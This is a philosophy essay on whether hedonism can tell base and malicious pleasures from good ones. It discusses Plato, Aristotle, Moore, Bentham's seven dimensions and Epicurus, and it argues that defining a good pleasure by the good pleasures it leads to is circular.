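# Base and malicious pleasures: can hedonism tell good pleasures from bad ones?

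## What hedonism says and which pleasures count against it

Hedonism about well-being is the view that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Epicurus taught a version of it in antiquity. It was most influential in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill based their moral theories on it. Few philosophers accept it now, but some, including Fred Feldman and Roger Crisp, have defended forms of it since 2000.

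Hedonists use the word "pleasure" broadly. Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) lists falling in love, solving a problem and reading a novel alongside chocolate and sex. A hedonist can also think that people who chase pleasure end up with less of it than people who care about other things, so the view does not amount to advice to chase pleasure.

People enjoy many things that are crude, spiteful or destructive. If pleasure is what makes a life good, these pleasures seem to add as much to a life as any others of the same size. Many philosophers have thought that no true theory of well-being could imply this.

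### Three questions about one enjoyment

Suppose a burglar steals a bottle of wine and enjoys drinking it. We can ask whether the enjoyment was good for the burglar, whether it made the world better, and whether it was right to take the bottle. Somebody could consistently answer yes, no and no. Only the first question is about well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how moral or admirable that life is.

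Heathwood distinguishes what is good for the burglar from what makes the world better, using the case of an undeserving person who receives some benefit. The benefit makes that person better off, perhaps without making the world any better. Whether an action is right is a further question. Fletcher (2008) points out in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism* that a theory of what is good implies nothing about rightness without a principle linking the two. Hedonistic utilitarians add the principle that everybody ought to produce as much net pleasure as possible. A hedonist could instead agree with Robert Nozick that people's rights limit what others may do to them, regardless of the good that might result. Fletcher thinks this combination is unusual but coherent.

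Much of the famous writing on bad pleasures is about whether they make the world better, rather than whether they are good for the person who has them. Feldblyum's *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* (2024) distinguishes "classic" hedonism, on which pleasure is the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake, from "prudential" hedonism, which concerns what is good for an individual. An argument against the classic view may not work against the prudential one.

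A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake (many authors write "intrinsic value"), and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of money, which would be worthless if nobody ever sold anything. One thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative, as when a pleasant evening's drinking leads to a wretched morning. Hedonism is a theory of final value. Hedonists agree that friendship and knowledge are good for people, and explain this by the pleasure they bring.

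### What pleasure is

On the felt-quality account, what makes an experience a pleasure is the way it feels. The standard difficulty comes from Henry Sidgwick, who compared the coarser sensual enjoyments with refined intellectual and emotional ones and could find no single quality common to them all. Defenders answer with Shelly Kagan's comparison with loudness, which Szutta, Sikora and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hedonism reconsidered — again*. A guitar and a piano sound quite different, yet both can be loud, and one can be louder than the other. Pleasantness might be common to very different experiences in the same way.

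On the attitudinal account, pleasure is a matter of a person's attitude towards something. Feldman's basic notion is attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so. The taste of salty peanuts is a pleasure for someone because they are pleased to be tasting it. Other attitudinal theorists appeal to desire instead of being pleased. Heathwood supports this family of views by imagining a creature that the supposed feeling of pleasure does not attract at all. A felt-quality theorist seems to have to say that the creature is enjoying itself, which is hard to believe. Szutta and colleagues are unpersuaded by attitudinal accounts, since a drinker who is trying to stop may still enjoy the taste of alcohol while disliking the fact of drinking it. They also ask whether people like experiences because they are pleasant, or whether experiences are pleasant because people like them.

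A hedonist can adopt either account, but the choice affects how one describes the troubling cases. If pleasure is a feeling, a bully's glee and a gardener's contentment may involve the same feeling with different causes. If pleasure is an attitude, it has an object, and the object of the bully's pleasure is someone's pain. The attitudinal account is therefore more useful to a philosopher who hopes to grade pleasures by their objects.

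### Three theses and a claim about amounts

Fletcher states hedonism in three theses. The article is about value in general, so the words "for a person" need adding to turn them into theses about well-being:

1. Only pleasures and pains have final value or disvalue for a person.
2. All pleasures have final value for the person who has them.
3. All pains have final disvalue for the person who has them.

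Base pleasures are a problem for the second thesis. Critics of the first thesis look for something besides pleasure that is good for people. The best-known cases in this literature, the experience machine and the deceived businessman, raise a different objection, about whether contact with reality matters.

These pleasures also raise a problem about how much value a pleasure has, which the theses leave open. Quantitative hedonists hold that a pleasure's value depends only on its amount, which is its intensity multiplied by its duration. Heathwood quotes a pair of cases from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In one, a drunkard is intensely pleased with breaking crockery. In the other, a man is taking in everything that is exquisite in *King Lear*. If each pleasure has an intensity of 10 and lasts 60 minutes, the amount is 600 in both cases, so a quantitative hedonist must rate the two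 pleasures as equally good for the men who have them.

Critics can object to this in two ways. The strong objection is that the drunkard's pleasure is worth nothing to him, or is bad for him, which contradicts the second thesis. The weak objection is that it is worth something, but less than the playgoer's. This weaker objection is consistent with all three theses and counts only against the quantitative claim. It is also much easier to believe, and even a hedonist can make it, as Mill did.

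### Base, malicious and harmful pleasures

A base pleasure is one that people think low, crude or degrading, whether or not it hurts anyone. Gluttony is a standard example, and so is the pleasure Moore's drunkard takes in breaking crockery, provided he harms no one else.

A malicious pleasure is pleasure in another person's pain or misfortune, whether or not the person who enjoys it caused it. For example, a novelist might read a harsh review of a rival's book, be delighted, and never tell anyone.

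A harmful pleasure is one whose pursuit or enjoyment causes harm, whether or not the person enjoys the harm. For example, a man who loves driving fast through villages may hit someone, even though he wishes nobody ill.

Some pleasures fall under two of these headings. A boy who trips a classmate for the fun of watching her fall has a pleasure that is both malicious and harmful. Such cases are vivid and so come up often, but they are poor tests, because a reader who recoils from the boy's pleasure may be reacting to the malice or to the harm. Any rule for sorting good pleasures from bad should be tested separately on the novelist's delight, which is malicious but harmless, and the driver's, which is harmful but not malicious. Andrew Moore and Joseph Burke draw related distinctions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* (revised in November 2026). They say critics may point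 to something bad that causes a pleasure, to something bad that is its object, or to something bad, such as a sadistic thought, of which the pleasure is a part.

### Plato, Aristotle and Moore

The objection is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias*. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, has told Socrates that the pleasant life consists in having large desires and constantly satisfying them. Socrates asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life. Callicles says that such a man would live pleasantly, and therefore happily. Socrates then asks whether this is still true if the man scratches more than his head, and brings up the life of catamites, men or boys who took the passive part in sex with other men and whom respectable Athenians despised. Instead of answering, Callicles asks, "Are you not ashamed, Socrates, to lead the discussion into such topics?"

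The scratching example is a weaker test of hedonism than it looks. Scratching is pleasant because it relieves an unpleasant itch, so a hedonist who counts pains as well as pleasures can deduct the itch. Few readers today share the contempt that Socrates relies on in the second example. This is a reason for caution throughout the debate, since a feeling that some pleasure is shameful may reflect only the prejudices of a time and place.

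Callicles holds out for a while for the sake of consistency, but later protests that of course he, like everyone else, regards some pleasures as better than others. Socrates at once proposes that the good ones are beneficial and the bad ones harmful, using the example of eating and drinking that produce health or ruin it. Callicles agrees. But this distinction is different from the one that embarrassed him, since nobody had suggested that the scratcher was damaging his health.

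In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle offers three possible replies to people who cited disgraceful pleasures to show that pleasure is not a good at all. Perhaps disgraceful things are not really pleasant. Perhaps the pleasures are desirable, but not from such sources, just as wealth is desirable but not as the reward of betrayal. Or perhaps pleasures differ in kind, and those from noble sources are different from those from shameful ones. Aristotle adds that no one would choose to get enjoyment by doing something extremely disgraceful, even if no pain ever followed. That last condition rules out the explanation that people shun disgraceful pleasures only because they expect to suffer for them later.

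Moore gives the most lurid version of the objection in the hedonism chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He is arguing against Sidgwick, who held that common sense roughly agrees with hedonism once one counts the consequences of each state. Moore replies that one must look at the states themselves, and that common opinion regards some of the "lowest forms of sexual enjoyment" as positively bad, though they may well be the most pleasant states anybody experiences. He then imagines a heaven with no contemplation of beauty and no personal affection, whose inhabitants get the greatest possible pleasure from "perpetual indulgence in bestiality". If such a place were attainable, Sidgwick would have to say that all human effort should go towards reaching it, which Moore considers both false and paradoxical.

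The example removes the hope that base pleasures always lose out in the long run, because the inhabitants of this heaven go on enjoying them indefinitely. It is less decisive about well-being. Moore is asking what is good as an end, which is a question about the value of the world, and a reader can find this world appalling and still suspect that life in it is very good for its inhabitants. The reader's reaction may also partly be a response to how the animals are treated.

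### The objection, premise by premise

With the drunkard as the test case, the strong objection to hedonism about well-being runs as follows.

1. If hedonism is true, every pleasure has final value for the person who has it.
2. The drunkard's delight in breaking crockery is a pleasure.
3. The drunkard's delight has no final value for the drunkard.
4. Therefore hedonism is false.

The weak objection revises the premises. The first is now that if quantitative hedonism is true, pleasures equal in amount have equal final value for those who have them. The second is that the drunkard's pleasure is equal in amount to the playgoer's, and the third is that the drunkard's pleasure is worth less to the drunkard than the playgoer's is to the playgoer. The conclusion is that quantitative hedonism is false.

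Both arguments are valid, so whether they are sound depends on their premises. The third premise needs the most care. It is about *final* value, so the drunkard's hangover is not evidence for it. It is also about value *for the drunkard*, so the fact that he is making a spectacle of himself doesn't support it either.

Moore and Burke list four replies open to hedonists. First, hedonists can accept that the drunkard's pleasure is good for him, as Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, said even of the "wretched pleasure" of malice. Second, they can deny that the case is one of pleasure. Third, they can say that the pleasure is good for the person but morally bad, and that critics have mistaken the moral verdict for one about well-being. Fourth, they can give up the first premise and say that nothing is good without pleasure, but that pleasure is good only when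 it meets some further condition, such as not being directed at anything bad.

### Could a bad pleasure be no pleasure at all?

Denying that bad pleasures are pleasures is the least promising of the four, and it is the first of Aristotle's three answers. Aristotle says that disgraceful things may please people of a vicious constitution without being pleasant, just as things may taste sweet or bitter to the sick without being so. Two chapters later, he makes the good person the measure of what is pleasant and concludes that base pleasures are not pleasures at all, "except to corrupt men".

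That exception defeats the argument as an objection to a theory of well-being, because the question is whether the corrupt man's pleasure is good for him. If the thing is pleasant to him, his life has a pleasure in it, and by the second thesis he is to that extent better off. The comparison with illness fails for the same reason. Wine that tastes bitter to a man with a fever may not be bitter wine, but he really does have a bitter taste in his mouth. Likewise, breaking crockery may not be a pleasant activity by the standard of the good person, but the drunkard still enjoys it, and hedonists count that enjoyment toward his well-being.

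To deny that the drunkard's pleasure is real, a hedonist must say either that he lacks the feeling other people have when they enjoy themselves, on the felt-quality account, or that he is not pleased, on the attitudinal account. The only reason to believe either is a wish to save hedonism. In some cases the denial is plausible on ordinary grounds. A compulsive scratcher, for example, may get brief relief but no enjoyment. Such cases are not counterexamples to hedonism, but plenty of others remain.

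A hedonist could insist, more generally, that whatever lacks value does not count as pleasure. This would make the second thesis true by definition, but useless. We would have to know whether the drunkard's experience was good for him before we could call it a pleasure, so its being a pleasure could not explain why it was good.

Even philosophers who tie pleasure closely to the good need not deny that bad pleasures are pleasures. Szutta and colleagues think that pleasure is a kind of awareness of something as good, and that it can mislead, as the senses can. On their view, a person who enjoys a harmful activity is mistaken about the activity but still feels pleasure. Aristotle, too, says in the later chapter that the pleasure proper to a bad activity is a bad pleasure, which suggests that he counts it as a pleasure. The drunkard, then, is enjoying himself, and a hedonist who wants to answer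 the objection will have to argue either that hedonism does not require all pleasures to be good for people, or that the drunkard's pleasure is good for him.

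## Bentham's answer: measure the amount and the consequences

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) wanted lawmakers to judge laws by the pleasure and pain they would produce, so he needed a way to estimate both. His method suggests an answer to the objection about base pleasures. A hedonist can grant that the drunkard's delight is good for him and still object to his getting drunk, because it also leads to a headache, a bill for broken crockery and perhaps a lost job. On this view, people object to base pleasures mostly because of their consequences.

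### The seven dimensions

In chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham lists seven things that make a pleasure or a pain count for more or less:

- intensity, or how strong it is;
- duration, or how long it lasts;
- certainty, or how likely it is to happen;
- propinquity, or how near it is in time;
- fecundity, or its chance of leading to more of the same, as when one pleasure leads to others;
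- purity, or its chance of not leading to the opposite, as when no pain follows a pleasure;
- extent, or how many people it affects.

A first piano lesson may be fecund, since it can lead to years of enjoyment. A bottle of gin is usually impure. A first cigarette may be both fecund and impure, if the smoker goes on to enjoy thousands more and then falls ill.

Bentham thinks that only some of the seven belong to the pleasure itself. Fecundity and purity, he says, are "in strictness" properties "only of the act, or other event" that produced it. Suppose two friends share a bottle of wine and enjoy it equally, and the next day one of them has a migraine. The migraine is a later effect of the drinking and doesn't change how much either of them enjoyed the evening. Extent concerns other people, so it doesn't affect how good a pleasure is for the person who has it.

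Bentham counts certainty and nearness when he considers a pleasure by itself, but they matter only to someone looking ahead, because a pleasure that has arrived is already certain and present. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only intensity and duration count toward a pleasure's intrinsic value for an individual. Nearness is an odd thing to count. Vogt's *What is Hedonism?* describes a passage in Plato's *Protagoras* that proposes an art of measuring pleasures and pains, partly to correct our tendency to see near ones as bigger than they are. Plato seems right where well-being is concerned, since a week by the sea adds as much to a life whether it comes this year or next. That leaves intensity and duration, which together make up the amount of a pleasure.

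Bentham judges an act by listing the pleasures and pains it seems to produce for one person, both at first and later, and subtracting the pains from the pleasures. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the results. Each person's total is separate, so one person's pleasures and pains don't change another's total.

Bentham did not expect anyone to do this whole calculation before every moral judgment, and he knew the arithmetic was an idealisation. Quinn (2013), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, quotes a manuscript in which Bentham says that money can be divided into countable parts but pleasure cannot. In another, Bentham admits that it is hard to weigh something valuable mainly for its intensity against something valuable mainly for its duration.

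### Malice, taken by itself

Bentham's remark about malice is part of an argument about motives in chapter 10 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He says a motive is a pleasure someone hopes to gain or a pain someone hopes to avoid. Because every sort of pleasure is good in itself and every sort of pain bad in itself, he concludes that no sort of motive is bad in itself.

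Bentham addresses malice, a seemingly obvious counterexample, in a footnote. He describes it as the pleasure a man takes in the thought of his adversary's pain. He says this "wretched pleasure" may be faint or short and must be impure, but that it "is as good as any other that is not more intense" while it lasts and before anything bad comes of it.

The footnote contradicts both the strong and the weak objection, since it implies that a malicious pleasure is good, and just as good as a decent pleasure of the same size.

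In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, Bentham explains that to take a pleasure "by itself" is to suppose that it neither prevents a greater pleasure nor produces a greater pain. In chapter 2 of the *Introduction*, he argues that only an ascetic, someone who disapproves of pleasure as such, could condemn even the most abominable pleasure that the worst of criminals ever got from a crime "if it stood alone". But he insists that it never does stand alone, because so much pain follows, or so great a chance of pain, that the pleasure is nothing in comparison. In his view, this is the only reason for punishing the criminal.

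Bentham's case against vicious pleasures depends on the factual claim that they always cause pain. If one caused none, he would have no objection to it.

### Push-pin and poetry

Push-pin was a children's game in which players tried to push one pin across another. In *The Rationale of Reward* (1825), Bentham says that, "prejudice apart", the game "is of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry". The remark comes in a chapter on the arts and sciences and what governments should do for them. Bentham holds that the arts of amusement are valuable exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield, so if push-pin gives more pleasure than music or poetry, it is more valuable than either.

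He then argues in push-pin's favour that everybody can play it, whereas only a few people enjoy poetry. He adds that push-pin is always innocent and poetry is not, because poets make their living by stirring up passions and prejudices. He thinks the Russian minister Potemkin was better occupied playing solitaire than he would have been reading the *Iliad* and acquiring a taste for blood.

Bentham thinks the fine arts are also useful because they occupy people who might otherwise turn to drink, slander or gambling, and he gives them much of the credit for the existence of a party opposed to war. But he objects to critics such as Joseph Addison, who made fun of acrostics and puppet shows and so, Bentham thinks, deprived people of harmless enjoyment. In his view, a taste is bad only if it is for something with a "mischievous tendency", so there is nothing wrong with a low amusement that does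 no harm.

Most people know a different line, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". According to the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's page on *The Rationale of Reward*, this is Mill's version, from his essay on Bentham. *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures* (Vergara, 2011) shows that G. E. Moore later called it Bentham's maxim, and that the Oxford philosopher Alan Ryan has repeated it more recently. Bentham's real sentence also needs some care. According to the editor's preface, the English text is based on a French edition that Étienne Dumont made from Bentham's manuscripts in 1811, though the editor went back to the manuscripts where he could.

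Vergara also argues that Mill was comparing pleasures by their value to the individual, while Bentham was comparing pastimes by their value to society. This is a good reading of the passage, since the number of people who can play push-pin matters to society but not to any one player. However, it does not show that Bentham thought some pleasures were better for a person than others of the same amount. In the footnote on malice, he is discussing one person's pleasure, and he ranks it equal to any other that is no more intense. So the popular line is a misquotation but a fair summary of what Bentham believed about the value of pleasures to the people who have them.

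### Epicurus's rule

Some two thousand years before Bentham, Epicurus drew the distinction that Bentham needed. He says in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that all pleasure is good, because it is naturally akin to us, and yet "not all pleasure is worthy of choice". In his view, we often pass over a pleasure because it would lead to a greater annoyance, and put up with a pain because it will lead to a greater pleasure. We have to measure pleasures and pains against each other, and sometimes treat a good thing as if it were bad.

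Vogt thinks this rule casts doubt on the claim that all pleasure is good, but the two are consistent if "good" describes what the pleasure itself adds to a life and "worthy of choice" describes the pleasure together with everything that comes with it. Similarly, a ten-pound refund is good to have, but it isn't worth claiming if the postage is fourteen pounds.

Epicurus had another way of dealing with base pleasures, which Bentham did not adopt. He defines pleasure as the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul, and he denies that drinking bouts and fine fish make a life pleasant. In *Vitae philosophorum*, Diogenes Laertius records Epicurus's maxim that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If so, the glutton at a banquet is no better off than someone who has had enough bread, and many base pleasures are smaller than they look. This is hard to believe, because a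 man who is in no pain seems to get more pleasure when he hears a very funny story.

### Three pleasures in one person's account

Suppose someone is choosing between three ways to spend a free evening. A drinking bout would give 10 units of pleasure now and cause 14 units of pain later. Studying would give 4 units of pleasure now and 9 later. Playing a cruel joke on a colleague would give 10 units of pleasure now and have no later effect on the joker, because nobody will find out who did it and the joker will feel no guilt. A unit can be any fixed amount of pleasure, and a unit of pain cancels a unit of pleasure.

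| | Now | Later | Total for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking bout | +10 | −14 | −4 |
| Study | +4 | +9 | +13 |
| Undetected cruel joke | +10 | 0 | +10 |

Someone who thought only about the evening would rank the drinking bout level with the joke and put study last. Once we count the later effects, study comes first, and the drinking bout is worse than an evening of feeling nothing in particular. A quantitative hedonist can reach these sensible verdicts without saying that drinking is low or that study is noble. The drinker's 10 units of pleasure are still good for the drinker, but the later effects take away 14.

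The joke is harder to fault. It gives as much pleasure as the drinking bout, and it is perfectly pure, because no pain follows for the joker. It has no fecundity, so it is worth less than the evening's study, but a pleasure that leads to nothing further can still be well worth having. The only remaining measure is extent, which brings in the colleague's pain, but that pain belongs in the colleague's account. A utilitarian who adds the two accounts together may conclude that the joke was wrong, but the joker's own total is 10 regardless of the colleague's.

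A follower of Bentham might reply that the joker could have been studying, and has given up 13 units for 10. That is true, but the same criticism would apply to an evening's swimming that gave 10 units and had no later effects, so it has nothing to do with cruelty. Nor does it apply if the joker had no other use for the time.

Likewise, if the novelist's private delight at a rival's bad review does the novelist no harm later, Bentham has no complaint about it on the novelist's behalf. The man who loves driving fast through villages injures someone, but this lowers his own total only if he suffers for it himself, through remorse, say, or a prison sentence. A pleasure can therefore be malicious, or harm somebody else, without making the person who has it worse off.

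### How far the reply goes

Bentham's reply explains much of people's distrust of base pleasures. Heavy drinking, gluttony and gambling often end badly for those who enjoy them, and most of us learned this long before we thought about theories of well-being. When we picture Moore's drunkard breaking crockery, it is hard not to picture the aftermath too. The playgoer's pleasure is likely to lead to others, since someone who can enjoy *King Lear* has many other plays to look forward to. If we still feel that the drunkard's pleasure is worth less than the playgoer's when the amounts are equal, a hedonist can suggest that we are counting the usual consequences of each.

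This mistake is easier to make because, as Vergara points out, the word "pleasure" can refer to an enjoyable activity, such as football, or to the feeling of enjoying it. "Drinking is a bad pleasure" is true of the activity for many people, but the objection to hedonism works only if it is true of the feeling.

But Bentham's verdicts depend on facts that could have been different. If the drinker has only an even chance of the 14-unit hangover, the expected pain is 7 units, and the drinking bout comes out 3 units ahead. On these figures, the bout is worth the risk whenever the chance of a hangover is below 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent. A pill that reduced the hangover to 2 units would put the bout 8 units ahead. Yet somebody who thinks drunken pleasures are degrading will still think so if the drinker takes the pill. Moore's heaven of bestial pleasures raises the same difficulty.

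Bentham could answer that he was writing for legislators, who have to deal with the world as it is. Cruel people tend to make enemies, and a habit of enjoying other people's pain may well spoil friendships that would have been worth more than the pleasure. This is a good reason for a legislator, or a parent, to discourage malice. It is less useful for defending a theory of well-being, which also has to be right about exceptions such as people who get away with a cruel joke, and these are not very rare.

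However reliable the consequences were, they also could not answer the strong objection, because Bentham's calculation is about which pleasures to choose and the objection is about their final value. So Bentham still accepts the result that his critics find incredible, though he can explain why they find it so.

His direct argument for that result, in chapter 10 of the *Introduction*, is that pleasure is good and pain is evil, or else the words good and evil "have no meaning". Yet we seem to understand a critic who says that the joker's pleasure is worthless, even if the critic is wrong.

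In Bentham's view, the hangover makes the drinking bout a bad choice, but the pleasure of it was still good. He does not define a good pleasure as one that leads to more pleasure, though a hedonist could use the calculation that way.

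## Is it circular to call a pleasure good because it leads to more pleasure?

Someone who calls a pleasure good because it leads to more pleasure could mean any of three things:

- A pleasure is useful if it leads to more pleasure of any kind.
- A pleasure is good if, and only if, it leads to more good pleasure.
- A pleasure has no value except the value of the pleasures that follow it.

People easily confuse these three because the same words fit them all. But they have different faults, and only the definition of "good pleasure" in terms of "more good pleasure" is circular.

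### More pleasure of any kind

We can find out whether a pleasure leads to more pleasure by looking at what follows it, without knowing which pleasures are good. So it is not circular to call a pleasure useful on these grounds. Bentham's fecundity is a measure of this sort. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, describes a broader view of the same type, on which anyone who judges a thing good is implicitly thinking of it as a means to pleasure.

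The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hedonist could say moral pleasures are no higher in quality than immoral ones, but are likely to lead to more pleasure or less pain later.

That may be true in general, but it is false of some people. A girl who enjoys mocking a classmate may become good at it, find friends who laugh, and enjoy many more afternoons of the same. Her first enjoyment is then as useful to her as a first piano lesson is to someone who grows up to love playing. A dying man's enjoyment of one last song leads to no further pleasure, so in this sense it is useless. If usefulness were the test of a good pleasure, the girl's pleasure would count as good and the dying man's would not.

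### More good pleasure

Counting only the *good* pleasures that follow is the obvious fix, but it requires us to have already decided which pleasures are good. We would say that the girl's mockery was not a good pleasure because it leads to more mockery, which we already think is bad, and that a child's delight in music was a good pleasure because it leads to more delight in music, which we already think is good.

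Suppose that each unit of music pleasure leads to two more units of music pleasure and nothing else, and that bullying pleasure works the same way, leading only to more bullying pleasure. We want to use the definition to decide which of these pleasures is good. The four possible answers are both, neither, only music and only bullying. We can assume each in turn and check whether it is consistent with the definition.

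| We suppose that the good kinds are | One unit of music then leads to | One unit of bullying then leads to | So the definition makes good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 units of good pleasure | 2 units of good pleasure | Both |
| Only music | 2 units of good pleasure | No good pleasure | Only music |
| Only bullying | No good pleasure | 2 units of good pleasure | Only bullying |
| Neither | No good pleasure | No good pleasure | Neither |

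All four answers fit this definition. A kind person and a cruel person could both adopt it without changing their minds about anything.

Logicians have studied definitions like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), by Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth, gives the example of an artificial term, G. Something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is G whatever else we suppose, and Xenocrates, whom the definition leaves out, is not. If we suppose that Plato is G, it follows from the definition that he is, and if we suppose that he is not, it follows that he is not. But supposing that Aristotle is G leads to the conclusion that he is not, and vice versa. Gupta and Mackereth compare Plato's case with the sentence "What I am now saying is true", which we can consistently take as true or as false.

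Music and bullying are both in Plato's position. No pleasure is in Socrates' position, because the definition does not identify any pleasure as good to begin with.

Some logicians think circular definitions can be respectable. According to Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions*, such a definition gets its content from a process of revision. We guess which things fall under the term, apply the definition to that guess to get a revised answer, and then apply the definition again to the revised answer. With the term G, we reach the same verdicts on Socrates and Xenocrates whatever our initial guess, so the definition is informative. In the music and bullying example, the revised answer is always identical to the guess, so we end up with the opinions we started with.

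The definition of good pleasure still has some content. If music led only to bullying and bullying only to music, we could not consistently call just one of them good. So once we have judged one pleasure, we can use the definition to judge others linked to it, but we cannot use it to make the first judgment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes a test that the logician Alessandro Padoa published in 1900. Statements fail to define a term if two different interpretations of the term both satisfy them while everything else stays the same. Here, we can keep all the facts about who enjoys what, and what comes of it, and interpret "good pleasure" as applying only to the pleasure of music or only to the pleasure of bullying. Both interpretations satisfy the definition, so it does not settle which pleasures are good.

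No extra rule based only on which pleasures lead to which can separate music from bullying, because they are exactly alike in that respect. If we count as good every pleasure that we consistently can, both are good, and if we count only those that the definition forces us to, neither is. A rule that separated them would have to mention some other difference, such as the fact that bullying has a victim.

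### Adding a starting point

A recursive definition avoids this problem. It fixes some cases independently and then extends the term to others by a rule. The Stanford entry's example is the definition of powers in arithmetic:

- m⁰ = 1
- mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m

The second line defines each power using a smaller one, so repeated steps lead back to the first line, and the definition only looks circular. For example, 2³ depends on 2², which depends on 2¹, which depends on 2⁰, which is 1. Working back up gives 2, 4 and 8. Without the first line, we would know only that each number in the series is double the one before, which is true of 1, 2, 4, 8 but also of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 0, 0, 0, 0.

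A recursive definition of a good pleasure might run as follows:

- Pleasure in music is good.
- Any pleasure that leads to a good pleasure is good.
- No other pleasure is good.

This gives a definite answer without being circular. Bullying leads only to more bullying and never to music, so it is not good. But bullying fails only because the opening line mentions music instead of bullying. Someone who swapped the two would get the opposite answer by equally sound logic.

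The rule that a pleasure is good if it leads to more pleasure has another problem. Suppose a boy joins the school orchestra to torment one of the violinists and comes to love the music. His pleasure in the tormenting led to pleasure in music, so by the rule it was a good pleasure. This is a fair reason to call it useful to him, but not a reason to think it had final value, which is what the objection to hedonism is about.

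### The same problem in numbers

We can also ask *how* good each pleasure is, once we include what it leads to. The natural formula is

v = r + gWv

Here v is the total value of a unit of each pleasure, and r is its starting value, before we count anything that follows. W records what leads to what. The discount g is a number below 1 that reduces the contribution of later pleasures. A pleasure is no worse for coming later, so g is best understood as the chance that the later pleasure comes. The total v appears on both sides because the value of what a pleasure leads to includes the value of what that leads to in turn, and so on.

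Suppose each unit leads to one more unit of its own kind. W is then the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. If g is 0.5, the formula becomes v = r + 0.5v, so each total is twice the starting value. A unit of music that starts at 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which adds up to 2.

| Starting values (music, bullying) | Total values (music, bullying) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
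| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

In the earlier example, each unit led to two more instead of one. With g at 0.5, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which grows without limit, but with g at 0.25 the totals are the same as in the table.

Starting values of (1, 0) do separate music from bullying, but only because music already starts with the higher value. The formula doubles the initial difference, so it can't separate the two if they start with equal values.

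This is not because v appears on both sides. The forum post *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* gives a harmless example of circularity, in which x = y − 1 and y = x/2. Each number is defined in terms of the other, but the equations have only one solution, x = −2 and y = −1. If instead x = y − 1 and y = x + 1, the two equations are equivalent, and x could be any number. The post compares this second pair to a landlord's explanation that a big dog is one that isn't small, and a small dog is one that isn't big.

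The formula for v is harmlessly circular, because each choice of starting values gives exactly one set of totals. The circular definition of a good pleasure is like the landlord's. Without the starting values and the discount, the formula becomes v = v, which every set of numbers satisfies.

Two pleasures with the same starting value can end up with different values if they differ in W. Suppose music and bullying both start at 1, but each unit of music leads to 0.5 more units of music, while each unit of bullying leads to 1.5 more units of bullying. With g at 0.5, music is worth about 1.33 and bullying is worth 4. So the formula can rank pleasures by how much more pleasure they lead to, but it sometimes ranks the cruel pleasure higher.

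### Nothing but what follows

Starting values of (0, 0) represent the view that a pleasure has no value except that of the pleasures that follow it. Few people would defend this view outright, but it is easy to adopt without noticing. Someone might say that an evening of music was good because it led to many more such evenings, and that those were good for the same reason. On this view, the total value of the evenings is zero, however many there are.

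In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues similarly that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". The same is true of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines extrinsic value as value that is not intrinsic. If every pleasure had only extrinsic value, pleasures would be like a line of people who each promise to pay you once the next person pays them, and making the line longer would not help if nobody in it had any money.

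In a human life, the chain of pleasures ends. Suppose a dying man's last pleasure is a song. If a pleasure is good only because it leads to more pleasure, the song is worthless. The pleasure before it led only to the song, so that was worthless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier pleasure, back to his first.

The circular definition allowed four answers when applied to kinds of pleasure, such as music and bullying, but it allows only one when applied to the individual pleasures of someone who will die. By the same reasoning, the person's last pleasure leads to no good pleasure, so it is not good. The pleasure before it is then not good either, and the same goes for every earlier one. The definition therefore implies that no mortal has ever had a good pleasure.

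A hedonist has no reason to accept any of this, since hedonists hold that all pleasures have final value. A thing can be good both in itself and for its results. Aristotle says that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for the sake of happiness, but also for themselves, since "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". A hedonist can say the same about the evening of music.

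### Later pleasure as evidence

Anyone who defines a good pleasure by the good pleasures it leads to faces a dilemma. If they have another way to tell which pleasures are good, they are using that to separate the pleasure of music from the pleasure of bullying, and the definition adds nothing. If they have no other way, the definition cannot separate the two. Definitions that rely on good judges, harm or worthy objects face a similar dilemma if they explain those notions in terms of good pleasure.

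The best way to avoid the circularity is to treat later pleasure as evidence that a pleasure was good, rather than as what makes it good. A fever is evidence of an infection in the same way, without being the infection itself. If good pleasures tend to lead to more pleasure, and bad ones tend to fade or end in trouble, then leading to many other pleasures is some evidence that a pleasure was good.

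The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often good pleasures lead to further pleasure than bad ones do. Suppose that 80 per cent of good pleasures lead to a lot more pleasure, and that 40 per cent of bad ones do. Someone who thinks a certain pleasure equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that it led to a lot more, should now think it about 67 per cent likely to be good (80 out of 120). If the two percentages were the same, learning this should not change their estimate. On this view, the girl who went on to enjoy years of mockery is a case of misleading evidence rather than a counterexample.

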